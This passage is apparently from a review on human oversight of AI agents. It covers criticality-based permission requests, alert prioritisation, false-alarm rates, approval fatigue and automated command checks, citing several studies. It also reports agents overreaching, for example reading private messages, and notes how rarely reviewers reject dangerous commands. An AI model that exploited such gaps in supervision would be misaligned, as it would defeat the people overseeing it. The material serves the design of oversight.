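An agent can also stop and ask, so that the supervisor doesn't have to spot critical moments herself. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, proposed an agent that asks permission only for critical actions. They use "criticality" here to mean an action's potential harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on people's ratings would estimate it from the wording of the agent's next step. "Put detergent into the salad" would score high because detergent is dangerous. Adding detergent to the laundry would also score high, and they accept this false alarm because telling the two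 apart takes common sense.

To set the threshold, people label a sample of actions by whether they would want the agent to ask first. The designer then picks the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the actions that need permission. This limits how many of those actions are missed in the sample, but not how often the agent asks needlessly, which depends on how many harmless actions also score above the threshold. Spielberg and Azaria did not build a model or run an experiment.

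Commercial agents now ask in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained its web-browsing agent to ask before actions such as purchases and emails. The agent asked in 91.0% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of critical ones such as payments. These figures measure how often the agent asks, not whether the user would notice that a payment is wrong.

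### Alerts for someone watching several machines

A person who supervises several machines can miss one alert while she looks at another. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained a program to decide what to highlight for a supervisor of four delivery drones, with 32 readings on the screen. A model of human gaze stands in for the supervisor. The program's reward at each step is

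$$R = -\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - \hat{x}_i| - H m$$

where $x_i$ is a reading, $\hat{x}_i$ is what the supervisor believes it to be, $w_i$ is its importance and $m$ is the number of highlights on the screen. Each highlight costs $H = 500$ per step. A wrong belief about whether a rotor works costs 100 per step, so a one-step highlight is worthwhile only if it corrects that belief more than five steps sooner, ignoring discounting.

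In one simulated case, a drone was in strong wind and a failed rotor had just started working again. The program highlighted the rotor until the simulated supervisor had seen it. It did not highlight the wind, which she had already looked at. A criticality score would have flagged the wind for as long as it was dangerous, because the score doesn't depend on what the supervisor knows. In other cases, the program failed to highlight something it should have. Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested the program with real users.

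A supervisor's trust in a robot also matters when the robot asks for help. In experiments with people reported in *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot that took this trust into account outperformed one that did not.

### How many alerts for each error?

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 20 of them costly errors, and a score flags the top 5%. The supervisor gets 500 alerts. The table uses the two catch rates that Grushin and colleagues measured just before their Beamrider agents lost a ship, 47% and 22%, and compares them with alerts at random:

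| | 47% caught | 22% caught | Random alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 9.4 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Errors missed | 10.6 | 15.6 | 19 |
| Alerts per error flagged | 53 | 114 | 500 |
| Unflagged decisions per missed error | 896 | 609 | 500 |

If each alert takes 30 seconds to check, the 500 alerts take a little over four hours, or 27 minutes per flagged error at the higher catch rate and 57 minutes at the lower one. Checking every decision would take 83 hours, or more than four hours per error. Twenty-seven minutes is well worth spending to prevent a crash, but even at the higher rate the supervisor has to dismiss about 52 false alarms for each real error.

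The number of alerts per flagged error rises as the agent improves. If the agent makes only 2 errors in 10,000 decisions and the score still flags 47% of errors, the supervisor gets about 530 alerts for each flagged error.

The bottom row matters for anyone who watches less closely when there is no alert. Even at the higher catch rate, an unflagged decision has about a 1 in 900 chance of being an error, compared with 1 in 500 for all decisions. A large safety margin looked up from the same score would be similarly weak evidence that the agent is about to act correctly.

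### Time and attention

These figures assume that the supervisor recognises every flagged error and reacts in time. In Beamrider, she would have had a fraction of a second to react. Menkes and colleagues doubt that anyone can explain each state in real time and expect an immediate decision, so they prepare the supervisor beforehand, as Huang and colleagues do. Software agents can give the supervisor more time than a moving car can, because they can usually delay an action such as a payment until she responds.

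Waiting does not ensure that the person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Each session included one clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers rejected. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a supervisor caught 13.6% of flagged errors in the example above, she would stop about one of the 20.

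The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users of the product approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read some questions, although people may just have more opinions about plans.

Fewer prompts might therefore help, but they did not in the one direct comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others saw only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven, and blocked 53.9%. Seven relevant prompts in ten is a far higher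 share than one in 53, yet people were no more careful. Some may have been happy for the assistant to do more than they had asked.

The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as how often it appears. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents. In 80 of those, the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts explain more clearly the consequences of an action and whether the user can reverse it. Showing the expected loss in familiar units would be one way to do that, though nobody has tested whether it makes supervisors more careful.

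Expertise does not guarantee attention either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who did not.

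These studies examined too many prompts, but none tested whether a supervisor who hears nothing for hours may pay less attention. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervisors do other tasks between alerts, but Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. OpenAI's agent pauses on sensitive websites, such as a bank's, if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This keeps the user at the screen, though they may still not be reading it.

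A user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well they block an agent's overreach. Yan's participants felt equally in control under every design, but those who set standing rules beforehand blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action.

### When the agent knows the task better

Huang's argument holds only if the supervisor can tell which states are critical and what the right action is. But in the Pac-Man study, viewers who saw only the start of play often preferred the weakest agent to the best one, apparently because the best agent's early moves looked reckless. A supervisor with the same impression would take control from an agent that was playing well.

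One response is to have another model check the agent. In the experiment with dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. Anthropic was testing its own product. It does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands, so the number of alerts per error is unknown.

The testers would also have added little as a second line of defence, since they rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This helps only if the reviewer catches errors that the check misses, which is more likely if she knows the system well and has only a few decisions to examine.
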